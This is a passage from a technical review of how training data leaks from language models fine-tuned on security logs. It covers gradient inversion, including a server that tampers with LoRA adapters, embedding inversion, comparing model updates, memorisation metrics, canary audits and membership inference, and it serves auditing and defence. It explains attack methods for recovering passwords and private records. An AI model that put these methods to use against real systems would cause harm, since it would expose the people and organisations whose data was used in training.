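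Long texts in large batches were harder for DAGER. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) first uses the gradient to narrow down the possible tokens, then generates candidate texts from them, and finally selects a small set whose gradients add up to the shared gradient. Li and Li tested it on film reviews of up to 512 tokens, using ROUGE-L, which also takes word order into account. For batches of 16 reviews on the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J, SOMP scored 76.4, against 31.6 for DAGER. It still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128, so mixing many records together is weak protection.

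Small amounts of noise are also less protective than they first seemed. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces DAGER's pass-or-fail check with a distance that the attack gradually reduces. In tests on Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights, using sequences of 16 tokens, the faintest noise added cut DAGER's score to zero, while TIGER scored 97.4 for one sequence and 83.9 for a batch of eight. With noise 100 times stronger, which still barely affected the accuracy of a model fine-tuned with it, TIGER scored 71.1 and 19.4. These tests only added noise, whereas differentially private training also limits each record's effect on the gradient, so the results don't show that such training fails.

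Organisations that train jointly often share only LoRA gradients to save bandwidth, and this blocks DAGER in many cases. The layer in the worked example has two outputs, so its gradient has two columns and can identify at most two tokens. A LoRA gradient has only as many useful columns as the adapter's rank. DAGER scored about 95 with a rank of 256, but Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) note in *MineGrad* that ranks typically run from 1 to 64, and a single log line can easily exceed 64 tokens.

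Sami and colleagues got round this limit by assuming a dishonest server. Before training starts, the server sends participants a base model and adapter weights that it has altered so that each column of the gradient reveals the token at one chosen position. By using several layers, it can read more tokens than the rank would otherwise allow. The attack recovered 97.8% to 99.8% of tokens from batches of eight texts, and 41.6% to 52.2% from batches of 64. The tampering ruins the model's accuracy, so an attentive participant could notice, but the server needs only one round.

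Other adapters may leak without tampering. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked small networks inserted after the embedding layer and between a model's other layers. They scored above 99 with batches of up to 128, but they say the attack does not directly apply to other fine-tuning methods, which would include standard LoRA.

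All of these experiments used ordinary text, such as film reviews, news and encyclopaedia articles, rather than security logs or network traffic. But the algebra doesn't depend on the kind of text. A batch of 32 log lines with 80 tokens each contains 2,560 tokens, well below the 4,096 numbers in a Llama 2 embedding, so DAGER's main condition would hold if the participants shared full gradients. A batch of 16 emails with 500 tokens each contains 8,000 tokens, which would be too many.

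Gradient inversion can succeed in the first round of training, before the model has memorised anything. A security team that shares gradients during joint training therefore can't judge this risk by testing the finished model. An outsider who receives only the finished model has no individual gradients to invert.

### Recovering text from embeddings

A company that wants to search its logs by meaning can convert each line into an embedding, a list of numbers, and keep the embeddings in a vector store. Someone who steals the store can use embedding inversion to turn the embeddings back into text, even if no model was ever trained on the logs.

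*ctELM* (2026) describes two ways to reconstruct text from its embedding. In GEIA, the attacker feeds the embedding to a language model in place of the first token and trains the model to write out the original sentence. In vec2text (Morris et al., 2023), one model guesses the text, and a second repeatedly compares the guess's embedding with the stolen one and edits the guess to bring the two closer.

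Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted vec2text to two commercial embedding models in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* They tested the attack on five categories of text, with 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each. With text-embedding-3-small, the more exposed of the two models, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitals and some spacing. They caution that these figures describe one attack on these texts and do not measure how often sensitive details are recovered.

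It is hard to say how well this would work on logs, because the closest category Elaasar and Lopes tested was short code snippets. The invented log line from the backup server has 172 characters, more than twice their maximum, and its most valuable part is a password that can't be predicted from the surrounding words. An attack might recover the command and the server name but get the password wrong. However, neighbouring log lines are often closely related, and *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that produces more coherent text by using several related embeddings together.

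The attacker usually needs more than the stolen embeddings. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), the attacks it compares all require either access to the embedding model or some texts paired with their embeddings. If the company used a commercial embedding service, the attacker can easily meet either requirement by buying access to the same service. Zero2Text, an attack from 2026, needs no leaked pairs or training. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker queries the embedding model to see which sentences have embeddings closest to the stolen one.

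*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) lists two existing defences, adding noise to the embeddings and multiplying them by a secret number. Noise strong enough to stop an attack may make searches less accurate. A simpler precaution is to give a vector store the same access rules as the logs it was built from, and to delete a line's embedding whenever the line is deleted.

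### Recovering prompts from hidden states

A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model's layer computes for a token. Hidden states reveal more than an ordinary embedding because the attacker has one list per token rather than one for the whole passage. *ctELM* cites 2024 work that recovered text from BERT's token-level embeddings.

An attacker with the weights of a model that predicts the next token could in principle use the same step-by-step search as DAGER. They would run every possible first token through the model, keep the one whose hidden state matches, and repeat for each later position. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, a 100-token prompt would take at most 3.2 million checks. Noise or rounding in the hidden states could make the matching less reliable.

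This recovers the prompt, not training data. It matters to a security team that runs the first layers of a model on its own machines and sends the hidden states to a cloud provider, which runs the remaining layers. If an analyst's prompt contains an incident report, the provider may be able to reconstruct the report even though it never received the text.

### Comparing a model before and after an update

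When a company retrains a model on new records, the differences between the old and new versions reflect those records. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Rühle and colleagues, 2019) found that comparing the two versions can reveal a surprising amount of detail about what changed in the training data. It proposed two measures, a differential score for how much more likely a phrase has become since the update and a differential rank for where the phrase falls among others by that score.

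The search for the personnel database server's IP address used the same kind of comparison. Applying that comparison to a monthly update could reveal the name of a server that first appeared in that month's logs.

Unlike embedding inversion, comparing two versions of a model recovers training data, and the attacker needs only log-probabilities from both. An employee could save the log-probabilities for a list of phrases each month and compare them after every update. A customer who receives a LoRA adapter for an open model doesn't have to wait for an update, because they already have the model with and without the adapter.

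A finished adapter is much harder to attack with gradient inversion. It combines the effects of many training steps on thousands of records, and its rank limits how many separate directions it can contain. DAGER recovered text after several local training steps, but from only 16 sentences at a time. A customer with an adapter would probably do better by scoring candidate values.

Comparing two versions of a model could also expose deleted data. If a company removes an employee's emails and retrains from the original model, phrases from those emails may become less likely in the new version. Anyone who kept the old version could look for the phrases whose probability fell most and learn what the company wanted to remove.

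## How is memorisation measured, and when does a match count as a leak?

A match between a model's output and a training record is evidence of a leak only if the model would have been unlikely to produce that output without training on the record. The main measures of memorisation test this in different ways, and each is incomplete.

A. Feder Cooper points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a long enough match is overwhelming evidence of memorisation, but that some memorised text can't be extracted, so a failed extraction is only weak evidence that the model didn't memorise the text.

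### Verbatim continuation

In the most common test, researchers split a training record in two, prompt the model with the first part and check whether greedy decoding produces the second part exactly. They usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, because shorter matches can be coincidences.

Cooper shows how a looser standard can overstate memorisation. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. The researchers gave each model a detailed summary of an excerpt, had it generate 100 versions of the excerpt, and counted every run of five or more words that appeared anywhere in the book. Five-word runs often match by chance, and the summaries supplied names, events and some of the book's own phrases. The researchers discounted five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but a model could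 still build a matching sentence from words scattered through the summary.

Cooper also objects that the study didn't run the same procedure on text the model can't have memorised, such as books published after its training. Without this negative control, nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is coincidence. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories, their method still counted 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale* as reproduced, although the model never produced more than 18 consecutive words of the novel.

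The 50-token rule doesn't suit security records, where a password may be only five tokens long. Length matters mainly because long matches are unlikely to occur by chance, and a short value can be just as unlikely. A random nine-digit number has a billion possibilities, so a model that produces the right one on its first attempt has probably memorised it. The evidence is much weaker if the number appears somewhere among millions of attempts.

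The result also depends on the prompt. When More and colleagues masked or removed random tokens in their prompts, extraction fell sharply. A tester who prompts with exact training text may therefore recover more than an outsider who remembers it imperfectly.

### Probability over many attempts

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure that allows for repeated sampling. A record is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the model has at least probability p of producing its ending at least once in n attempts. The tester doesn't need to make the attempts, because one pass through the model gives the probability of producing the ending in a single attempt, and the tester can calculate the probability for n attempts from that.

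Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 Enron emails that were in the public training data of the Pythia models. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the model with 2.8 billion weights, while repeated sampling extracted 9.04%. For the model with 12 billion weights, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The choice of measure can also change which model looks safer. Greedy decoding extracted more from a Pythia model with 1 billion weights than from GPT-Neo, a model of similar size, but repeated sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo.

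A greedy test can also overstate the risk from someone who can make only a few random attempts. If an email counts as extracted once the chance of success reaches 50%, they would need more than 17 attempts per email on the 2.8-billion-weight model to match the greedy rate.

With enough attempts, a model might produce some endings by luck. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on 10,000 emails that the model had not seen, from a dataset for testing spam filters. With 500,000 attempts and a required success probability of 90%, 4.4% of the Enron emails counted as extractable, compared with only 0.3% of the unseen ones. This is good evidence that luck explains little of the result. Unseen emails from the same company would have been a stricter control, because they would probably share more standard phrases with the Enron archive.

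### Counterfactual memorisation

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned the comparison between models trained with and without a record into a score:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy is the share of a record's tokens that the model predicts correctly, given the real text before each one. The averages were estimated by training 400 small models on each of three datasets. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about two million documents, so any given document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and not in that of the other 300.

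An old press notice in capital letters scored 0.65. A stock-market article written from a template scored 0.04, because models trained without it had still been trained on nearly identical articles. The measure therefore gives low scores to text that a model could have learned from similar examples, which is useful for logs, where most lines follow templates.

But this measure can also miss a real leak, because when a password appears in 50 log lines, each line gets a low score. Averaging over a whole record can hide a secret too. In a 500-token email, a five-token phone number can change the score by at most 0.01, so a tester looking for the phone number should score only those five tokens. The biggest obstacle is cost, since few companies can afford to train hundreds of models for an audit.

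### Membership inference and false accusations

The true-positive rate of a membership inference test is the share of members (records in the training data) that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Many studies summarise both with the AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

Averages like this can hide a serious privacy risk to a few people. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for any person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

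Carlini and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested an attack that flagged images as members of the training set if an image classifier had a low loss on them. The attack was right 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Their own attack trains models with and without a record, then checks which group's losses on that record are closer to the target model's. At low false-positive rates, it identified ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

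The false-positive rate matters so much because members are often rare. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 candidate records, of which 100 were in the training data. A test with an 80% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate correctly flags 80 members, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 non-members. Only 80 of its 1,079 accusations are right, or about 7%. The general formula is

share of accusations that are right = (T × m) / (T × m + F × (1 − m))

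where T is the true-positive rate, F the false-positive rate and m the share of candidates that are members. Lowering F helps greatly if T stays at 80%, though in practice a stricter threshold also misses more members:

| False-positive rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 80 | about 100 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 80 | about 10 | 89% |

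If half the candidates were members, as in many benchmarks, the test in the first row would be right 99% of the time. A good benchmark result can therefore be a poor predictor of how well an attacker would do when searching a long list of employees or machines.

Extraction also produces false positives. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) generated 20 possible endings for each of 1,000 training passages and ranked them. The top-ranked ending was right only about half the time, even though the benchmark's passages were chosen to be fairly easy to extract. The best filter kept 41% of the right endings and 5% of the wrong ones. Applied to about 500 of each, it would keep roughly 205 right endings and 25 wrong ones, so nearly nine in ten of those kept would be right. It would also discard about 300 right endings.

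### Canaries and exposure

A tester can avoid the question of what a model might have learned elsewhere by making up a secret, planting it in the training data and checking whether the model retains it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, called such a secret a canary. They score it by how highly the model ranks it among all the values the tester could have planted:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

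Suppose the canary is a random four-digit door code. The tester puts each of the 10,000 possible codes into the same sentence and ranks them by the probability the model assigns. If the planted code comes first, its exposure is log₂(10,000) − log₂(1) = 13.29 bits, the maximum. At rank 100, it is 6.64 bits, and at rank 5,000, it is 1 bit. A model that learned nothing about the planted codes would rank them at random, so their median exposure would be about 1 bit.

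Exposure can detect that a model gives the right code a slightly higher probability, long before the model would write it out. But a high exposure doesn't mean the model will write the code when someone asks for it. In one test by Carlini and colleagues, a model ranked a planted nine-digit number first among a billion candidates. The number began with 2, but the model's most likely first digit was 0, so greedy decoding from the start of the number would have missed it.

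The meaning of an exposure score also depends on the number of candidates. An exposure of 13.29 bits is enough to identify a four-digit code, but a nine-digit number with the same exposure would rank only about 100,000th.

### Guesses that look like memorisation

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested how often apparent leaks are guesses from a common pattern, such as first.last@company. They prompted three models with personal details from the models' public training data, in 32 languages, and measured how much of each answer already appeared in the prompt. For the largest model, this overlap averaged 90% for the email addresses it recovered and 50% for those it missed. When they counted only answers with less than 50% overlap, recovery fell almost to zero.

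When the prompts gave a person's name but not the original text, about 80% of the recovered addresses were Gmail addresses, and most followed a common name pattern. The models could produce addresses that were not in their training data. Many of the recovered phone numbers came from prompts that already contained nearly the same number, such as a fax number that differed by one digit.

A correctly guessed address can still help someone send Hanna Bakker a fraudulent email, but it doesn't show that the model memorised her messages. It doesn't rule out memorisation either, since a model can memorise an address that it could also have guessed. Luo and colleagues studied only pretraining, and fine-tuning can cause much stronger memorisation. Al Sahili and colleagues recovered at least a third of the phone numbers that appeared just once in the emails they used for fine-tuning.

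A model can also predict fields in network records correctly without having memorised the records. If 60% of the connections in a capture go to port 443, a model that always answers 443 will get 60% of the ports right. A tester can detect this by running the same test on connections held back from training. If the model does equally well on them, its correct answers come from general patterns in the traffic.

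Held-back records are a fair comparison only if they resemble the training records. Researchers have often compared older text that a model was trained on with newer text that it wasn't. *SoK* (2024), a critique of such tests, describes a classifier that uses only the words in a text, without any access to the model. It could still separate members from non-members, largely by the years they mentioned. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reports an AUC of 75.3% for a similar classifier on scientific papers split by date. A company that compared March's logs with June's would have the same problem, because the dates and software versions would differ.

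Drawing members and non-members from the same source avoids this but makes the test harder. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons why such tests often fail on pretrained models. A model that sees a huge dataset once may retain little of each record, and members and non-members may share so much text that they are hard to tell apart. The second problem is especially likely with repetitive logs.

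Before training, a company can hold back a random sample of records from the same weeks and machines, remove any near-copies of the training records, and then check whether a word-only classifier can tell the sample from the training records. When Al Sahili and colleagues ran this kind of check on 15,000 extracted endings, the word-only classifier had an AUC of 64.2%. That is better than chance (50%), but well below the 87.5% of their best test, which used the model's probabilities.

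### How canary design changes the result

Canaries avoid most of these problems, but they are useful only if they behave like the real secrets. *The Secret Sharer* advised that a canary's exact format makes little difference. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI, October 2026) showed that other features of its design can change the result completely. The researchers fine-tuned four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, to turn rough email drafts into formal emails. In most runs, they planted 64 canaries among 66,176 training examples. Each canary was an email from a fictitious sender with a random four-digit code.

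Training adjusted the model only to predict the finished email, which always contained the code. The draft showed the code, showed it in an encoded form, or had "[redacted]" in its place. After training, the researchers hid the code in the draft and ranked the correct code among all 10,000 codes.

When each canary appeared 64 times in training with its code redacted from the draft, every model reproduced all 64 codes. When the drafts showed the codes, no model reproduced any, and exposure stayed near chance. These models had learned to copy the code from the draft instead of associating it with the sender. When given a draft with a different code, they copied that code.

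Encoded codes usually gave intermediate results. One encoding wrote the code in binary, and another used a sequence of fruit names. After 64 appearances, the two models tested could convert all 64 training codes from either encoding. Of 256 new codes, they converted none from binary and at most five from fruit names, so they had mostly learned particular pairs instead of the conversion rule.

The other experiments on emails redacted the code during training. Repetition increased memorisation, as expected. In the model with 1.7 billion weights, median exposure was about 4 bits after eight appearances and reached the maximum of 13.29 bits after 16.

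Position in training mattered too. Moving the same eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80 bits. But a second task showed that later is not always worse. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' questions sorted by purpose, and added a fictitious customer name and reference code to each canary. They either kept the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, constant or reduced it gradually:

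| When the eight appearances came | Median exposure, constant learning rate | Median exposure, falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

The model had less time to forget the later canaries when the learning rate was constant, but if the rate was falling, the last steps were probably too small for it to learn much.

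The most surprising result was that a canary's exposure depended on how often the other canaries appeared. In the email task, canaries that appeared twice had exposure near chance when all the canaries appeared twice, but well above chance when others appeared up to 64 times. In Banking77, mixing repetition counts in this way raised the median exposure of canaries that appeared four times from 3.36 bits to the maximum.

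The order of the canaries also affected exposure. In the Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, the researchers moved a second group of 64 canaries from just after the first group to just before it. Exposure rose for 86% of the first group, with a median increase of 4.77 bits, although those canaries were unchanged. The researchers don't know why. In one run, 512 different canaries that appeared once each didn't have this effect, so brief training on the format probably isn't enough to cause it.

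The main findings also held for models that process images. The team trained four of them to find buttons and fields in screenshots, and added canaries with instructions to type a longer code such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, median exposure was only 1.39 bits after 128 appearances when the screenshot showed the code. When the screenshot hid the code, exposure reached the maximum of 14.29 bits after four appearances. That maximum means the code ranked first among 20,000 candidates, not among the roughly 8.8 trillion possible codes.

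### What a low score can establish

An auditor who tested only visible codes would have found almost no memorisation, even though the same training setup led the model to memorise hidden codes after a few repetitions. A low score under one protocol therefore doesn't establish a low risk. The canaries have to match how the company's secrets appear in training. For example, suppose a company fine-tunes a model to draft replies to incident tickets, and redacts passwords from the tickets but not from the replies. The model is then trained to produce passwords that its input doesn't contain, which is the condition that led to the most memorisation.

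Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing each canary with its secret visible, with it hidden, and with it replaced by another value, and reporting exposure separately from exact recovery. They also advise auditors to record the learning rate and when each canary appeared, and to test other plausible timings and mixtures of canaries. Their results come from synthetic codes in selected fine-tuning tasks, so the exposure figures don't predict how often a real password would leak, and results may differ for descriptions of people and events. The recovery tests used ordinary prompts, so a determined attacker might extract codes that those prompts did not recover.

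## Why do overfitting, repetition and rare values raise the risk?

An overfitted model has a lower loss on its training records than on new records of the same kind. An attacker can use this difference to guess which records were in the training data. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) worked out how much a very simple attack gains from it.

### From overfitting to membership inference

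The attacker receives one record, which is equally likely to come from the training data or to be new. Yeom and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so a blind guess scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. Suppose that the loss on any record lies between 0 and a limit B. The attacker computes the record's loss and answers "member" with probability 1 − loss/B. On average, this gives

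true-positive rate = 1 − (average training loss)/B

false-positive rate = 1 − (average test loss)/B

advantage = (average test loss − average training loss)/B

A language model's loss has no upper limit, but the attacker can set one, for example by counting any loss above 10 as 10. If the average capped loss is 1.2 on training records and 2.0 on new ones, the true-positive rate is 88%, the false-positive rate is 80% and the advantage is 0.08. The attacker would be right 54% of the time. For a classifier scored only as right or wrong, the limit B is 1. An alert classifier that is right on 98% of its training alerts and 83% of new ones therefore gives the attacker an advantage of 0.15.

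This is a crude attack, and better ones can reveal more from the same model. A large gap between training and test loss therefore guarantees some leakage, but a model with a small gap can still leak. Yeom and colleagues proved this second point with a rigged training algorithm that taught the model coded answers to special queries, one set for each training record. Anyone with the secret keys could identify the training records almost perfectly, while the model behaved normally on all other queries.

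An average can mislead even when no one has manipulated it. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 records and the model memorises 20 of them, which lowers the loss on each by 3. Those 20 records add only 20 × 3 / 100,000 = 0.0006 to the average gap, far too little to notice.

### Memorisation before overtraining

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues tested whether memorisation begins only with "overtraining", their term for the stage at which the loss on new text stops falling and begins to rise. They trained a small network, with about 600,000 weights, on financial news that contained one planted nine-digit number.

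The number's exposure was already 3 bits after one pass over the data and 8 bits after three. In a run on a smaller sample, the loss on new text was lowest after ten passes, and exposure reached its maximum at the same point. The model had memorised the number while it was still getting better at predicting new text, so a company that stops training when this loss is lowest can still have a model that retains secrets.

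The usual remedies for overfitting didn't help either. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced overtraining but had no effect on exposure. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made no significant difference. The team could still extract the planted number after storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which made the model much smaller than a compressed copy of its training text.

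The same happened with real secrets when Carlini and colleagues trained separate models on the emails of individual Enron employees. They stopped training each model when its loss on new text was lowest, and extracted three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they looked for.

### Does accurate learning require memorisation?

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, offers a reason why a well-trained model would memorise unusual examples. Many datasets have a long tail, meaning many rare kinds of example that together make up a substantial share of the data. Suppose a classifier's training data contains a single alert from an old tape-backup server, labelled as a false alarm. Memorising that label is useful if similar alerts will recur, but not if the server has been retired. One example isn't enough to determine which is the case, so a learner that ignores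 all one-off examples will also miss the useful ones.

Feldman turned this into a lower bound on a classifier's error:

error ≥ best achievable error + τ × (number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the expected frequency of a kind of example, given that it appeared exactly once in the training data. Feldman considered 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In this case τ is 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the examples appear only once. A learner that fails to fit those examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable, which is about 15%.

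The argument concerns labels, so it doesn't directly cover passwords. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extends it to predicting the next symbol in a sequence. The paper constructs tasks in which any sufficiently accurate model must encode nearly everything about many of its one-off examples, including details that don't matter for the task. This happens because the examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the learner can't tell which is which. The proofs don't show that an attacker could efficiently recover this information from the model.

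A hostname such as hr-db01 will appear in next month's logs, so a model that has learned it will predict those logs better. The password in a nightly backup command also recurs, so retaining it lowers the loss on future log lines. A single-use access code never recurs, so remembering it doesn't improve later predictions. The training program can't distinguish these strings the first time they appear.

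But the company can, because its engineers know that whatever follows "--pass" is a password and that nobody needs the model to predict it. A model can usually sort alerts without knowing the password. Feldman's argument therefore helps explain why ordinarily trained models retain secrets, but it doesn't show that a useful security model has to retain them.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports experiments on images and language that support the theory, but says it is unclear whether the settings the theory was proved for represent typical datasets.

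More data can reduce the need to memorise. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, studied recognising members of a group from a few examples. In the simplest version, the amount of irrelevant information that an accurate model must retain is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of values in each example and n is the number of examples. When the data contains many groups, those with the fewest examples contribute most to this amount. In a company's logs, those could be the machines that write only a few lines a month.

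### Rare in the world, frequent in the logs

Rarity and repetition can both raise the risk for the same value, because a value that is rare in the world can be frequent in one organisation's records. "Tulip-7719" may appear nowhere on the public web, yet a nightly backup job writes it to the log 365 times a year. An employee's mobile number may be in the signature of every email she sends, and a few internal IP addresses may account for much of a traffic capture.

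The value is worth stealing because it is rare in the world. The original model couldn't have guessed such a rare value, so a correct answer is strong evidence of memorisation. But the value is repeated in the company's records, which gives the model many chances to learn it.

Surprising values also produce a strong training signal. The model gives each possible token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If it gave the correct token probability p, the gradient with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p. That size is 0.05 for a predictable word with a probability of 0.95, and 0.999 for a piece of a password with a probability of 0.001. The probability of a surprising string also has to rise further before the model will reproduce it, which is why repetition matters so much.

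### Repeated text and repeated passes

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel showed in 2022 that deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, reduces privacy risks in language models. In logs, it is difficult to decide what counts as a repeat. The nightly backup lines all have different timestamps, so a program that deletes only identical lines would keep them all, including their 365 copies of the password. A company should therefore count how often each sensitive value appears, as well as each line.

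Partial repeats are also linked to memorisation. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) compared memorised passages with others that were equally easy for the original model to learn, and counted how often each passage's eight-token runs occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. In one group of chatbot conversations, the median count was about 4,500 for memorised passages and 106 for the others. The Enron emails showed the opposite pattern in one model, probably because many of them share templates such as headers and disclaimers. With 32-token runs, the memorised emails had more overlap.

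Repetition doesn't settle the matter alone, since OpenAI's canary study found that codes visible in the input went unmemorised however often they appeared.

A second training pass over the data has much the same effect as duplicating every record. If a password appears in 20 log lines, the model processes it 100 times in five passes. In *PrivAuditor*, a 2024 benchmark, Zhu, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights for one to five passes and found that membership inference generally improved with each additional pass.

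### Updates, model size and timing

The number of passes is not the same as the number of optimiser updates, the steps in which training changes the weights:

updates = records × passes / batch size

Three passes over 3,000 records take 1,125 updates with a batch size of 8, but only about 141 with a batch size of 64. Two models can therefore train on every record equally often but receive very different numbers of updates. Zhu and colleagues didn't separate the effect of repetition from that of the number of updates, but Kapelinski and Kreutz examine the role of updates in their work on incident-response models.

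Larger models memorise more of their training data. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on the same data. The share of passages memorised grew in proportion to N^0.39 for chatbot conversations, N^0.43 for code and N^0.83 for web pages, where N is the number of weights. A model ten times as large would memorise 2.5 to 6.8 times as many passages, depending on the type of data. Five sizes are too few to estimate the exponents precisely, and for code the plausible range runs from 0.15 to 0.72. The largest model also memorised 93% to 95% of the passages that the smallest did, so a leak found in a small test model will probably be present in a larger one trained on the same records.

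The timing of a secret in training has a less regular effect. When Carlini and colleagues measured exposure after every batch, it jumped each time the model trained on the planted number and then tended to fall until the next pass, so a secret in the last batches has less time to fade. The OpenAI study found the same with a constant learning rate, but not when the rate had fallen close to zero by the end of training.

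### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on scientific papers published after GPT-2 was trained. They kept the dataset size constant, varied the number of copies of each text from 1 to 20, and trained for ten passes. With 20 copies, the model saw each text 200 times.

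They then generated 1,000 samples from each model without giving it any of the training text, and ran a plagiarism detector on the results. For the smallest model with full fine-tuning and 20 copies, the detector found paraphrased training text in more than half the samples. With LoRA, the rate stayed close to zero for every model size and number of copies.

This is encouraging, but a thousand unprompted samples test only the weakest kind of attack. Wang and Li also used the same learning rate for both methods. That rate is more typical of LoRA than of full fine-tuning, which may have exaggerated the difference.

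Attacks that use the model's probabilities find more. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 7 billion weights on documents about companies' climate policies, and tested it with 1,000 training records and 1,000 others. They compared its probabilities with those of a reference model and reached an AUC of 88.2% after full fine-tuning and 73.5% after LoRA. LoRA reduced leakage with almost no loss of accuracy at the task (67.4%, compared with 67.7% for full fine-tuning), but an attacker could still do much better than chance. Membership was harder to infer for a set of database queries, whose records were nearly identical in structure, so average results for repetitive logs may also look reassuring.

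Even a tiny adapter can memorise a training record. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 (7 billion weights) for three passes on about 3,000 short reports of drug side effects. A rank-1 adapter on a single type of weight matrix, with only 262,144 trainable weights, gave an AUC of 68% to 80%, depending on the matrix. Leakage grew with the rank but levelled off at around rank 50. In a separate test, Savine repeated one report 16 times in the training data. Given the first half of that report, a model with a rank-1 adapter reproduced the remaining 26 tokens exactly at a low temperature, but matched only six in a row at a higher one.

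The booking assistants from which researchers extracted customers' travel plans also used LoRA. A company that sends adapters to customers should assume that recipients will prompt the adapted model with likely openings and read the log-probabilities. This is a much stronger test than the one on which LoRA did well.

### Predicting memorisation before training

Borkar and colleagues showed that it is often possible to predict, before training, which records a model will memorise. They fine-tuned models from three families for one pass over a million 128-token passages from six kinds of text. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given a 50-token prompt from it, reproduced the next 50 tokens verbatim. They excluded passages that the model could already complete before fine-tuning.

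They then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from measurements on the original model alone. The measurements were how far zlib could compress a passage, how unlikely the passage was under the model, and how much the loss on it fell after one trial gradient step. For a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, the classifier's AUC ranged from 90.0% on chatbot conversations to 99.9% on books, and was 98.5% on Enron emails.

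The results for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights show how much this could help. The middle column comes from a fresh set of passages, and the last from retraining without the passages that the classifier ranked riskiest:

| Type of text | Passages memorised | Share of memorised passages found in the riskiest 1% | Passages memorised after removing the riskiest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.039% | 99.2% | 0% |
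| Books | 0.072% | 85.4% | 0% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.86% | 71.5% | 0.01% |
| Code | 3.72% | 29.3% | 1.87% |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.87% | 9.0% | 2.90% |

Removing a random 10% made little difference, and removing the riskiest 10% barely affected the model's performance. Where memorisation is common, the method finds a smaller share of it, partly because the riskiest 1% is too small to contain it all. Business email may have the same problem, since the Pythia model memorised 4.59% of the Enron passages in a single pass, about 300 times its rate for web pages.

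A company would need at least one fine-tuning run to train the classifier, but the run could use a smaller model or different data. A classifier trained on the smallest Qwen2.5 model predicted what the largest would memorise with an AUC of 96.5% for web pages and 90.9% for code, but only 73.4% for conversations.

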